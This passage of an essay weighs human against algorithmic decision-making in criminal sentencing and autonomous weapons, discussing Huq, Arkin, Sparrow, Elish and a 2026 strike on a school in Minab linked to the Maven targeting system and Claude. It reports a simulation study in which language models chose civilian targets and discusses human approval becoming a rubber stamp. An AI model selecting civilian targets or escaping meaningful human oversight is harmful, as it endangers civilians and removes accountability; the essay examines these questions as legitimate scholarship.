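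The first justification is the easiest to answer. American constitutional law promises a process that keeps errors to an acceptable level over many cases, not a correct decision in each one, and by that measure a computer may well do better than people. Besides the New York bail study, Huq cites an estimate that the share of released domestic violence defendants who offend again would fall from 20% to 10% if a program decided whom to release. He notes that other researchers doubt whether anyone can predict violence by individuals. If they are right, the program should not make those decisions, but a judge's predictions deserve no more trust than the program's.

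A program's errors may also fall mostly on one racial group. Huq takes this seriously, but he argues that returning the decisions to judges doesn't solve it, because judges' errors can be just as unevenly spread and judges may make more of them.

### Being heard and being given reasons

The burglar might want a hearing to correct the file, for instance if the shoplifter was someone else with the same name. He might accept the facts and ask for an exception. Or he might just want to explain himself to somebody before he goes to prison.

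Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Taylor needed a second look, but it isn't clear that only a person could have provided one. The tools Huq was writing about mostly turned a fixed list of facts into a score, and people had no way to argue with them. With a language model, the burglar can give a statement in his own words, answer questions about the shoplifting conviction, and take more time than a busy judge could spare. Moor's tests apply to whether the model would identify a good reason for an exception, because that is a question about its competence.

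It is harder to say what a program would have to do to give the burglar reasons. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi of Yale Law School supposes that an AI system could accurately predict how a good judge would decide a case. The prediction would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, but a valid judgment has to rest on the kind of rationale we expect of a court. On this view, a program could arrive at the right sentence, 18 months, without making a valid judgment.

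The objection is strong against a program that only predicts. It is weaker against one that works through the law and the facts before it answers, if the reasoning it writes down actually produces the sentence. A court can test that to some extent. If the written reasoning gives the burglar's debt no weight, a clerk can delete the debt from the file and run the case again many times to see whether the sentence changes. Nobody can run this test on a judge, who may also have settled on 18 months first and found the reasons afterwards.

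Huq adds that governments often give no reasons for what they do. Police officers stop people in the street without justifying it, the US Supreme Court turns down most appeals without explanation, and legislatures change millions of lives without having to defend their choices. These examples make it hard to argue that every official act without reasons wrongs the person it affects, though people's tolerance of unexplained power in some places doesn't make it acceptable in a sentencing court.

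The remaining case is the burglar who wants to speak even though he knows that nothing he says will change the result. Some legal scholars hold that people need to explain their actions and lose some of their self-worth if they can't. Huq replies that current law gives this interest little weight in comparable situations and that few people seriously object, which is some reason to doubt its importance. He admits that practice is only a rough guide to what matters morally.

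The legal scholar T.R.S. Allan argued that the law has a moral claim on citizens' allegiance because it lets them take part as responsible equals. Huq didn't find this compelling as a general account of what makes a state legitimate, but he wrote that he was not sure he had "a complete response" to it. Allan's argument is probably the best form of the argument for a hearing, because it concerns the burglar's standing as a citizen and not how he feels afterwards. But it would take a further argument to show that the burglar can't take part in this way unless the judge is human.

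### Being treated as an individual

Eric Loomis, the defendant in the Wisconsin case about the COMPAS risk score, complained that the score rested on statistics about how other people had behaved. The burglar could make the same complaint. Suppose that 30 of every 100 young men with his record commit another burglary within two years. If the program lengthens his sentence for that reason, it punishes him partly for what other people did, and 70 of every 100 men in his position will serve extra time to prevent a crime they weren't going to commit.

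The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's argument and said that the score merely gave the judge "more complete information". A better reply is that a judge who thinks young men with debts and a record tend to reoffend is also relying on other people's behaviour, remembered less exactly and perhaps from a few vivid cases. Nobody can predict what a stranger will do without generalising about people like him. A program can at least use narrower generalisations, because it can consider many more facts about the burglar at once. If it is wrong to punish him for a prediction, it is wrong whether a judge or a program makes it, and the remedy is to sentence people only for what they have done, a rule that a program could also follow.

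In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue more broadly that something is lost when a person's life becomes data. A database records what people do but not why. The burglar's entry would show a burglary, a shoplifting conviction and no job, but not how he came to owe the money or that he was ashamed to meet his neighbour on the stairs. They compare this to summarising the plot of a Shakespeare play, which leaves out the most important part, the language.

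This argument is partly out of date. The programs that Solove and Matsumi had in mind needed numbers, whereas a language model can read a letter from the burglar's mother. Courts were also reducing people to numbers well before they had computers, for instance by looking up a sentence in a table according to the offence and the number of earlier convictions. And more detail doesn't always help the defendant, since a judge who sees the burglar may be swayed by his clothes and accent.

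Another part of their argument is harder to dismiss. How long a sentence should be depends on what punishment is for, so there is often no "accurate" sentence for a program to find. A program can predict whether the burglar will reoffend, but the prediction doesn't determine how much that risk should count against, say, his remorse or his age. Solove and Matsumi fear that a court will give risk more weight simply because it has a precise figure for it. If so, better programs may make the problem worse, because a more reliable figure will be harder to ignore, and courts may come to give the other purposes of punishment less weight without anyone having decided that they should.

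They also doubt that a machine can make value judgements at all, because emotions help people see what matters and a machine doesn't feel anything. They say algorithms are "not yet prepared" for such decisions and might never be. This resembles Weizenbaum's argument without the "always and necessarily", so evidence about how well programs handle moral questions could count against it.

### Dignity and a right to a better machine

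Huq argues that the common objection that machine decisions offend against dignity can't settle anything until someone defines "dignity". He cites a survey that found five different uses of the word by US Supreme Court justices alone. He also argues that a hearing before a person can itself be humiliating, especially in a court or benefits office that gets through cases quickly. A powerful stranger goes over your failings in public and may rule against you out of prejudice or dislike. An impersonal machine does none of this, so it may protect some people's dignity better.

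Other people's examples support him. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) gives lotteries as a case where we may prefer a fully automatic process even with a great deal at stake, because we don't want anyone judging who deserves to win. A woman who has to prove to a benefits office that she is too ill to work might feel the same way. The burglar's position is different because a public hearing also protects him, by letting his family and the newspapers see what the court is doing to him. A private exchange with a program would spare him embarrassment but remove that protection. A court could hold a program's hearings in public, but then much of the embarrassment would return.

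Huq's fourth justification, about effects on society, raises serious problems that a right to a human decision seems badly suited to solving. He explained why in a shorter article for Psyche, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. During the pandemic, examination boards used statistical predictions to grade students who couldn't sit their final tests. If families can appeal to a person, those with money and confidence will appeal most, whether or not the program got their child's grade wrong. Some will win higher grades than their children deserve, while poorer students keep marks that are too low. Even though everyone has the same right to appeal, using it could leave the grades more unequal than the program had made them.

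Huq's alternative is a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. In statistics, forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Huq also wants someone to check how many errors a program makes and whether they fall mainly on vulnerable groups. The program's designers should have to justify their choices given the best technology available, and the program should respect due process and privacy. He would enforce the right through compulsory audits or an ombudsman, because individual lawsuits give a distorted picture of how a program performs.

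The best test of this proposal is MiDAS, a system that Michigan introduced in October 2013 to handle unemployment claims. By 2015 it had labelled 40,195 claims fraudulent without human involvement, and about 85% of those labels were false. Because the state charged heavy penalties for fraud, the agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million. When people worked with the system, the share of false accusations was about 44%. Human involvement therefore helped a great deal, as one would expect with such a poor program, but a right to a human decision would still have left claimants with that 44% error rate. Huq concludes that they needed a decent method of detecting fraud.

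Huq would still leave the burglar's sentence to a human judge for now. He would keep machines out of decisions where there is nothing suitable to predict, and out of ethical or morally charged judgements, which a sentence usually involves. He justifies these exclusions by the technology's practical limits, not by anyone's right to a human decision. On his view, then, if a program one day became good at moral judgement, it could sentence the burglar without denying him anything he was owed.

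Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees with Huq that the proper question is which method decides better. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, he also suggests that people may eventually claim a moral or legal right to a machine decision. Suppose a judge had given the burglar three years, and the program, which has a better record, would have given him 18 months. If the burglar is entitled to the better decision, it is hard to see why he should have to accept the judge's.

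A right like that would need limits. If defendants could see both sentences before choosing, they would all take the shorter one, and sentencing would be more lenient overall than either the judge or the program intended. Defendants would have to choose before seeing either sentence, or the legislature would have to choose for everyone. The program would also need a good record on the question in dispute, which is hard to establish when people disagree about what a sentence is for.

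### A judge who could stand in the dock

A better program could in principle give the burglar everything he has asked for so far, including a chance to speak, honest reasons and close attention to his case. The legal philosopher John Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), argues that people debating computer judges have paid too much attention to outputs, such as whether decisions conform to the law, and too little to the process. He says we should value explainability, answerability and reciprocity in the process itself. Better technology may provide explanations, but it is much less obvious that it could provide someone to answer for the sentence, or a judge on the same footing as the burglar. Tasioulas concludes only that replacing judges with computers could have drawbacks that a comparison of outputs wouldn't show, and he doesn't rule out replacing them.

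The best-known argument about how a judge should stand in relation to the person judged comes from Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. They expected the argument that people catch machines' errors to weaken as machines improved, so they looked for one that would still hold. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should be open to the effects of such decisions themselves. A judge who sentences a burglar lives under the same burglary law and could one day be a defendant, as could every juror. This gives judges and jurors a sense of "there but for the grace of god", and makes a verdict something that citizens impose on one another as equals. A program can't be in the defendant's position, because it can't be sent to prison, however much it knows about prison.

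Taken strictly, the principle also rules out some human judges. An immigration judge who is a citizen can order people out of the country but can't be deported, and an adult who sentences a fourteen-year-old boy is too old to be tried in juvenile court. Few people think that these judges wrong everyone who comes before them. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that such judges can still imagine being in the other person's place. But then the principle depends on the ability to imagine this, and they would have to show that a program can't have an adequate substitute for that ability.

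Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, gives what is probably the strongest reply. Role reversal is valuable because of the ends it serves, and we may be able to achieve those ends another way with AI judges. One of those ends could be restraint. People with power over others are sometimes cruel, so judges need a reason not to be, and a judge who might face the same law has one. If the citizens who adopt a sentencing program would all be subject to it, they have the same reason to make it humane. Role reversal then still holds, but between the citizens who set up the program and the citizens it sentences.

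This works only if role reversal is a means to something else, and in criminal law the relationship arguably matters in itself. A sentence expresses blame as well as keeping the burglar off the streets, and blame from someone who is bound by the same rules and could have broken them is different from a penalty that a machine calculates. A defender of the program can say that the community does the blaming and the program only works out how much, just as a statute can condemn burglary without being a person. How convincing this is depends on whether blame in general is enough, or whether somebody has to consider this particular burglar and blame him.

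Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add an argument about mercy in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*. They claim that being able to change places with defendants makes judges merciful, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate it even in principle. A February 2026 lecture by Brennan-Marquez suggests why. According to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), justice is about what people deserve, while mercy is by definition undeserved and legal rules can't fully explain it. If a program took six months off the sentence of everyone who met certain conditions, the burglar who met them would be entitled to the reduction, so it wouldn't be mercy. If the program took six months off at random, his reduction would be luck rather than mercy.

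Modern programs don't have to follow explicit rules or toss coins, so there may be other possibilities, and the summary of the lecture says only that mercy will be "far harder" to automate. Human mercy can also be partial. Judges may find it easiest to imagine themselves in the place of defendants who remind them of their own children, and may show no mercy to a burglar from another part of town.

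### The Non-Delegable Core

Weizenbaum wanted to keep computers out of court because of something he thought they lacked. *The Non-Delegable Core* (Engin and Hand, 2025) argues that democratic legitimacy requires certain decisions to stay under human authority, however capable the computer is. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea of this core, which consists of government decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or call for moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. The burglar's sentence arguably meets all four descriptions.

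They argue that a person must take part in making such decisions, and that watching from a distance or reviewing the result later is not enough. Officials can record what a program does, inspect its logic and audit its results, so in that sense the program is answerable. But accountability, on their view, requires someone who bears responsibility and whom others can punish, remove or overrule. They also argue that authority must pass from the voters to the decision through an unbroken chain, which must end in a person rather than a program.

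Engin and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people wrote the rules the program follows, so its decisions are theirs. They reply that these decisions are in the core partly because no one could write adequate rules beforehand, and that people who write a rule haven't decided a case they never foresaw. The second is that another program could check the first, but they say this only adds a program to the chain. The third, which they consider the strongest, is that a good program can be more consistent than a human bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept this completely, but say that it improves what the system does without providing anyone to answer for it.

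But a government can make someone answerable for a decision they didn't make. Some British and Australian laws already do this by making an official responsible for the computer. Engin and colleagues themselves describe an older style of government in which ministers were personally responsible for every decision made under their authority, including thousands by officials they had never met. Engin and colleagues can reply that an official still decided each case and could be disciplined for it. That is true, but they are then asking for two responsible people where one might be enough, and the need for accountability doesn't by itself explain why both are needed.

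Australia's Robodebt scheme gives them some support. The government gradually removed human review from automated debt notices. Hundreds of thousands of the debts later turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. When nobody has had to look at a case and approve it, it can be hard to tell who is responsible, even if someone is formally responsible. But the inquiry might have been much simpler if the law had made one named official answerable for the error rate from the start.

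Engin and colleagues also describe an "accountability-capability paradox". The better a program performs, the harder it is for anyone to second-guess it, so people defer to it more and eventually delegate the decision without meaning to. A judge who accepts the program's 18 months, and every other sentence it recommends, because it is nearly always right is present but no longer decides anything. To satisfy the Non-Delegable Core, the judge has to be willing to disagree with a program that usually decides better.

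### The price of a human decision

That willingness can lead to more wrong decisions, and for the parts of a sentence with a checkable answer, it is possible to estimate how many a veto adds. Suppose that a court aims to imprison the defendants who would reoffend on probation and give the rest probation. If the program predicts 900 of 1,000 defendants correctly, and the judges catch half of its mistakes but wrongly overrule a fifth of its correct predictions, together they get 770 right, which is 130 fewer than the program alone. Some of the extra mistakes imprison people who would not have reoffended, and others give probation to people who do reoffend. These figures are invented, and better judges would add fewer mistakes, but the experiments on people who overrule good programs suggest that human vetoes often do make decisions less accurate.

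Brennan-Marquez and Henderson hold that role reversal gives a reason to keep human judges even if machines become better in every measurable way. That reason may be good, but it has to be weighed against the claims of people who go to prison because a judge overruled a correct prediction. If the program were only slightly more accurate than the judges, a defendant might sensibly prefer to be sentenced by an equal. But if it would spare half the people whom judges imprison needlessly, it would be hard to tell those people that the court had kept its judges out of respect for them. Engin and colleagues make the general point that a government also fails the public when it declines to use a system that would materially improve people's lives.

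Rejecting an accurate tool can do serious harm even when nobody is being judged. Huq recounts that Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding dangerous water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to letting people choose where to dig, and they found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Families waiting for clean water have a strong interest in the city digging in the right place. Because the decision is about pipes, not a person who could change places with the engineer, arguments about equality and blame don't seem to apply, although residents could still reasonably want a say in whose street came first.

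Requiring a human to decide does the least harm, or at least nobody can show that it does much, where a decision has no right answer. If reasonable people disagree about whether a burglar deserves 12 months or 18, no track record can prove that a judge who chooses 12 has made a mistake. Blame and mercy also matter most in these decisions. A legislature could therefore let a program estimate the risk of reoffending and have a judge decide what the burglar deserves. The danger, which Solove and Matsumi described, is that the judge will give the estimate too much weight because it is a number.

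Courts will also be tempted to avoid this problem by keeping a judge for show. The program would choose the sentence, and the judge would read it out. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser warn that people who wrongly think a human is in charge may suffer an injury to their dignity and lose a real opportunity to contest the decision. The burglar might use his one chance to speak to appeal to the compassion of a judge who can't reduce his sentence. If the court were openly automatic, he could at least direct his arguments at the program.

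A less harmful way to keep real human authority would be to let the judge shorten the program's sentence but never lengthen it. Nobody would spend extra months in prison because a judge had overruled the program. Some people would be free earlier than the program advised, and a few of them would commit crimes that the full sentence would have prevented. Judges would also show mercy unevenly. A burglar who moves his judge might serve a year, while another with the same record who is too nervous to say much serves the full 18 months.

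## May a computer decide to kill?

A court can release a burglar it has jailed for too long, but an army can't undo a killing. That makes war the hardest test for both views. If any decision has to stay with people, it is presumably the decision to kill. But if a machine would kill fewer of the wrong people, an army that refused to use it would be accepting deaths it could avoid.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each attack. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. A drone whose operator chooses every target is not autonomous in this sense. Some autonomous weapons are decades old. In Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Laurent Gisel, head of the weapons unit at the International Committee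 of the Red Cross (ICRC), cites anti-personnel mines and ship defences that fire at incoming missiles. He is more worried about newer weapons that search for targets.

### Arkin's case for robot soldiers

Suppose a car speeds towards a military checkpoint at dusk. The driver may be a suicide bomber, or a farmer who hasn't seen the sign. A soldier has a few seconds to decide whether to shoot, and waiting could be fatal. A robot could wait for much stronger evidence, because if the driver turned out to be a bomber, the army would lose only a machine.

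This is the core of the comparative argument that the American roboticist Ronald Arkin made in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). A robot also feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge, and it can quickly combine information from many sensors. People under stress often fit new facts into a story they already believe. Arkin hoped robots would avoid this habit, which he noted may have contributed to the Vincennes shooting down an airliner.

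Arkin compared robots with real soldiers rather than expecting the robots to behave perfectly. He used a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About 10% admitted to mistreating non-combatants, and respondents with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

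Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" as a safeguard, a component between the program that suggests an attack and the weapon that carries it out. It would block any attack that broke a rule drawn from the laws of war or the mission's orders. It would also require a positive reason to fire, so the robot would hold fire by default. If an attack passed both checks, the governor would weigh the target's importance against the likely harm to civilians and look for the least harmful way to attack. Arkin had narrow tasks in mind, such as clearing buildings, and later supported a moratorium until robots had been shown to do better than people.

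The law professor Rosa Brooks, a former Pentagon official, made the same argument more bluntly. Practical Ethics' *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?* quotes her as saying that people are "horrible" at deciding who should live and die. If computers turned out to be much better, she thought, the real question would be whether we could ethically refuse to let them decide.

### What evidence would prove him right?

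The laws of war require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. The first requirement often has a clear standard, since a driver, for example, either was a bomber or wasn't. The second is less clear, because nobody can look up whether destroying a bridge was worth ten civilian lives. Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have decided. A record can show how many civilians each side's robots and soldiers killed, but not how many of those deaths were disproportionate.

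Even counting wrongful killings is hard. In the Iraq survey, only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. Some errors also leave no trace. The law protects a combatant who surrenders or is wounded after someone activates a weapon, but if the weapon kills him, he can't show that he was about to surrender.

The checkpoint at least allows a partial test. The army could have a program recommend when to shoot while soldiers made the decisions. Whenever the soldiers held fire and the car turned out to be harmless, researchers could check whether the program had recommended shooting. They would learn much less from the cars that soldiers shot at, for the same reason that they can learn little from bail records about defendants whom judges jailed.

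Little of the existing evidence makes the comparison Arkin needs. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three chose some civilian targets, with an average per simulation of 3.47 for LLaMA and 0.90 for Gemini, and they tolerated more harm to civilians as the crises went on. These models are now well out of date, and nobody had adapted them for military use. The results show that the choice of model matters, but they can't show whether people would have done better, because no officers played the same crises.

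Computers have been compared with people on a simpler task, identifying objects. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the American military's Maven Smart System, which gathers intelligence and recommends targets, could correctly identify objects about 60% of the time. Bloomberg's 2024 report on Maven said soldiers identified tanks correctly 84% of the time. That was a reason not to hand the task to the computer at the time, though software can improve faster than people's eyesight.

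Arkin's argument is also mostly about the error rate per encounter, but the number of deaths depends on the number of encounters too. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill someone in 2 of every 100 attacks and robots in only 1. If robots are so cheap and quick that the army makes three times as many attacks, they will wrongly kill three people for every two the soldiers would have killed. The comparative view allows for counting these extra deaths, but an army that tests its robots only one encounter at a time will miss them.

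Practical Ethics also warns that a machine that does better than a person 99.99% of the time might fail in a bizarre and far more destructive way in the remaining 0.01%, whereas a person's worst mistakes have some limits. People also start massacres, so it is not obvious that their worst errors are smaller. But copies of a robot, like copies of a bail program, would all have the same faults.

### Dignity and the authority to kill

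Some critics think even a perfect record at the checkpoint would not justify letting a computer decide to kill. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that killing is legitimate only if a person has judged that this use of lethal force is justified. He compared this with due process in court. Even an enemy combatant has a right to life and may not be killed arbitrarily. Asaro thought a machine's decision to kill is always arbitrary because a machine can't consider what it means to take a life. In his view, commanders have no authority to hand that judgement to a machine.

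Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines lack morality and mortality and should therefore not have life-and-death powers over people. He later argued that death by algorithm treats its targets as interchangeable objects and denies them any chance, however hopeless, of appealing to the humanity of whoever is about to kill them. Gisel similarly objects that such weapons reduce people to data.

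A soldier under fire usually can't expect anyone to consider his case the way a judge considers a defendant's. An artillery crew may shell a map reference 20 kilometres away without seeing anyone there. If dignity required a person to consider each target individually, much of ordinary warfare would violate it.

Asaro could answer that an officer at least judged that shelling this place at this time was justified. But a captain who puts a robot at a checkpoint for the evening has also judged that it is justified to shoot at drivers who behave in a certain way. The difference is how much the captain leaves undecided. The objection is therefore weak against a robot that guards one road for an hour, and much stronger against a weapon that spends a month hunting across a province for anyone who fits a description.

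The most direct reply is that the farmer in the car would probably rather live than be killed by a human's decision. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher has questioned whether it makes any difference to victims' dignity if the aircraft that bombs them has a pilot. Suppose robots would wrongly kill one driver for every two that soldiers wrongly kill. An army that keeps using soldiers out of respect for drivers' dignity then lets an extra driver die, without having asked any drivers which they would prefer.

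A defender of the categorical view can say that the driver has no right to give up dignity, much as a court might be wrong to use a sentencing program even if every defendant agreed. That answer is consistent, but it requires people to accept a greater risk of death for the sake of a dignity they might not care about. It is more persuasive if the robot's advantage is small or uncertain, as it would be given the evidence so far.

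### Killing for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for an objection to letting robots kill that would hold even if the robots always chose correctly. They imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. His country goes to war with theirs, so he enlists, follows every rule and kills only people he may lawfully kill. Most of us would still rather send someone else. They infer that a soldier's reasons for killing matter morally, as well as whom he kills.

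A robot isn't racist, but they think it can't act for good reasons either, because it has no reasons. They compare it to a sociopath who obeys the laws of war without caring about anyone. Its decisions would therefore be morally deficient in at least one respect, even if otherwise identical to a good soldier's.

The racist may bother us because of what he might do next rather than because of his reasons. We expect him to break the rules once nobody is watching. If we suppose that he never will, so that only his reasons are left to object to, some of the unease disappears. A robot's lack of reasons may also not matter if the people who sent it had good ones, just as nobody minds that a bullet has no motives. Purves and colleagues can reply that a bullet doesn't choose its target, but then the robot's reasons matter only to the extent that its controllers have left the choice to it.

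Something can also be deficient in one respect and still be better overall. Someone who accepts the whole argument could still send the robot if it would save enough lives, just as a general might send the racist if no one else could disarm a bomb. The argument gives a reason against autonomous weapons that doesn't depend on their record, but a good enough record could outweigh that reason.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

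In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asks who is to blame when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. Sparrow holds that war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, because we owe this even to our enemies. He considers three candidates for that responsibility and rejects them all.

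The programmer might be responsible if their carelessness caused the attack. But suppose the programmer warned the army that the aircraft would sometimes choose the wrong targets. The aircraft also learns from experience, so nobody could fully predict its choices. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmer would then be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

Sparrow argues that the more the aircraft decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander who sent it for an attack the commander neither ordered nor could have foreseen. Commanders already accept that shells sometimes miss, but a shell, unlike the aircraft, doesn't choose its target.

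That leaves the machine, but Sparrow argues that we could hold it responsible only if we could punish it, and nothing we did to it would count as punishment unless it could suffer. Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, adds that a computer can't wrong anyone, because it doesn't grasp moral reasons. Accusing it of wronging someone would be nearly as absurd as accusing a heart attack of violating someone's right to life.

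If people can predict and control the weapon well enough to answer for what it does, it isn't autonomous in Sparrow's sense. If they can't, there may be nobody to blame, and he concludes that using it would be unethical.

A common reply is that armies have always delegated killing and the law already covers it. Commanders are liable for their troops' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This rule is hard to apply to machines, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and a machine can't have criminal intent. But a commander is also responsible for choosing to use a weapon, just as someone who lets a hungry tiger loose in a village is to blame for the deaths it causes.

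This reply works well for reckless commanders, but it doesn't cover a careful one whose well-tested weapon did something nobody expected. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), compare such a weapon to other engineered products. Engineers and regulators set a tolerable failure rate for a bridge, and they are responsible for setting it low enough and for making sure the bridge meets it. If a bridge meets that standard but still collapses in a freak storm, it may be that nobody is to blame, and we don't conclude that building bridges is wrong.

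Sparrow could say that a bridge isn't supposed to kill anyone. But people also cause blameless deaths in war, for example when a soldier reasonably mistakes a farmer for a bomber. If a responsibility gap made a weapon impermissible whatever its record, these killings would seem to rule out human soldiers too. The gap is still a reason to settle in advance who will answer for a weapon's failure rate. Alrawashdeh would let computers make decisions that apply rules people have made, if somebody is willing to take responsibility for the results.

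### The moral crumple zone

A government can always close the gap by blaming somebody. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that when a complicated automated system has an accident, the nearest human operator may take the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

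One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the order to close it. The operators made serious mistakes, and much of the early blame fell on them, although the panel had misled them. In the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to pilots who were used to having it fly the plane. They responded badly, and 228 people died.

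Both cases show how someone can be formally in control without the information, time or practice to use that control, though they don't show that the operators were blameless. The same could happen to an officer who approves targets that a computer recommends. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, warns that targeting may become so fast that the human decision is little more than a "rubber stamp", as Manson and Chang report in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*. If the officer takes the blame for a bad strike, the responsibility gap will look closed, but the officer may not deserve that blame.

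### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, including 123 children, none older than 13. An Iranian prosecutor put the total at 156. US forces were using Palantir's Maven system, which included Anthropic's language model Claude. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

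The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. An American analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school a Guard facility and that Maven recommended it as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). They also said that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much and that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site.

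The parties describe the strike very differently:

- **The US government.** President Trump suggested that Iran could be to blame. By 11 March, a preliminary military finding held the United States responsible, according to The New York Times (2026). Officially, the government had said by June only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a nearby base. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, as O'Connor (2026) notes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.
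- **The military command.** Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI helped staff process information while people kept the final authority over what to attack, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.
- **Former American officials.** They blamed human analysts who had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, suggests that AI might have caught the error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.
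- **The companies.** Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he didn't know what role Claude had played, but believed that a human had made the final decision.
- **Iran and the UN.** Iran's ambassador to the UN accused the United States and Israel of using AI as an instrument of aggression. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, whatever part software played in it.

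Several of these accounts could be true together: people left a false entry in a database, Maven turned it into a recommendation, and someone approved it. The public doesn't know what that person saw, how long they had, or whether they would have looked harder if the recommendation had come from a colleague. Without those facts, the statement that a human made the final decision doesn't establish how much control the human had. It could also put the blame on a junior officer, as Elish describes.

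The strike shows that a human approval step is not enough to prevent a disaster, but not that AI made one more likely. In 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after intelligence staff relied on faulty maps and on databases that had not been updated when the embassy moved. To measure Maven's effect, researchers would need to know how often such errors occur with and without it. American forces hit 13,000 targets in little over a month, and nobody has published a check of how many were mistakes. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", not in whether a person or a machine decides.

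Minab also complicates Arkin's argument. Nobody there seems to have acted out of fear or anger, and a robot that obeyed the laws of war perfectly but relied on the same database would have attacked the same building. A robot that could observe the site directly, however, might have detected the playground. The American command has drawn a similar lesson, since it responded to the strike by expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

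### Petrov and the five missiles

People who want to keep humans in charge often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when the computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov could not launch anything himself. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he correctly told them it was a false alarm.

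He had several reasons. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, he didn't fully trust the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. He later said he had put the odds of a real attack at about even. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

Petrov's judgement resembles Meehl's case of the broken leg, because he knew something that the warning system didn't take into account. So a person can sometimes add something to an automated warning. But engineers could have written his main reason into the program as a rule that five missiles without radar confirmation are probably an error. Petrov also thought that his colleagues, who had a purely military education, might have passed the warning on, and one correct judgement is almost no evidence of how often officers get it right. A different report might not have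 led to war anyway, since his superiors might also have waited for the radar.

A better argument for human control of nuclear launches than the Petrov case is that launching on a false warning would start a nuclear war, which is much worse than waiting after a real one. Waiting is also terrible, but the incoming missiles would land either way, and a country with missiles on submarines can still retaliate. It therefore makes sense to require several independent confirmations before a launch, including a person's agreement. Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, built to order retaliation if the country's leaders were dead, reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker.

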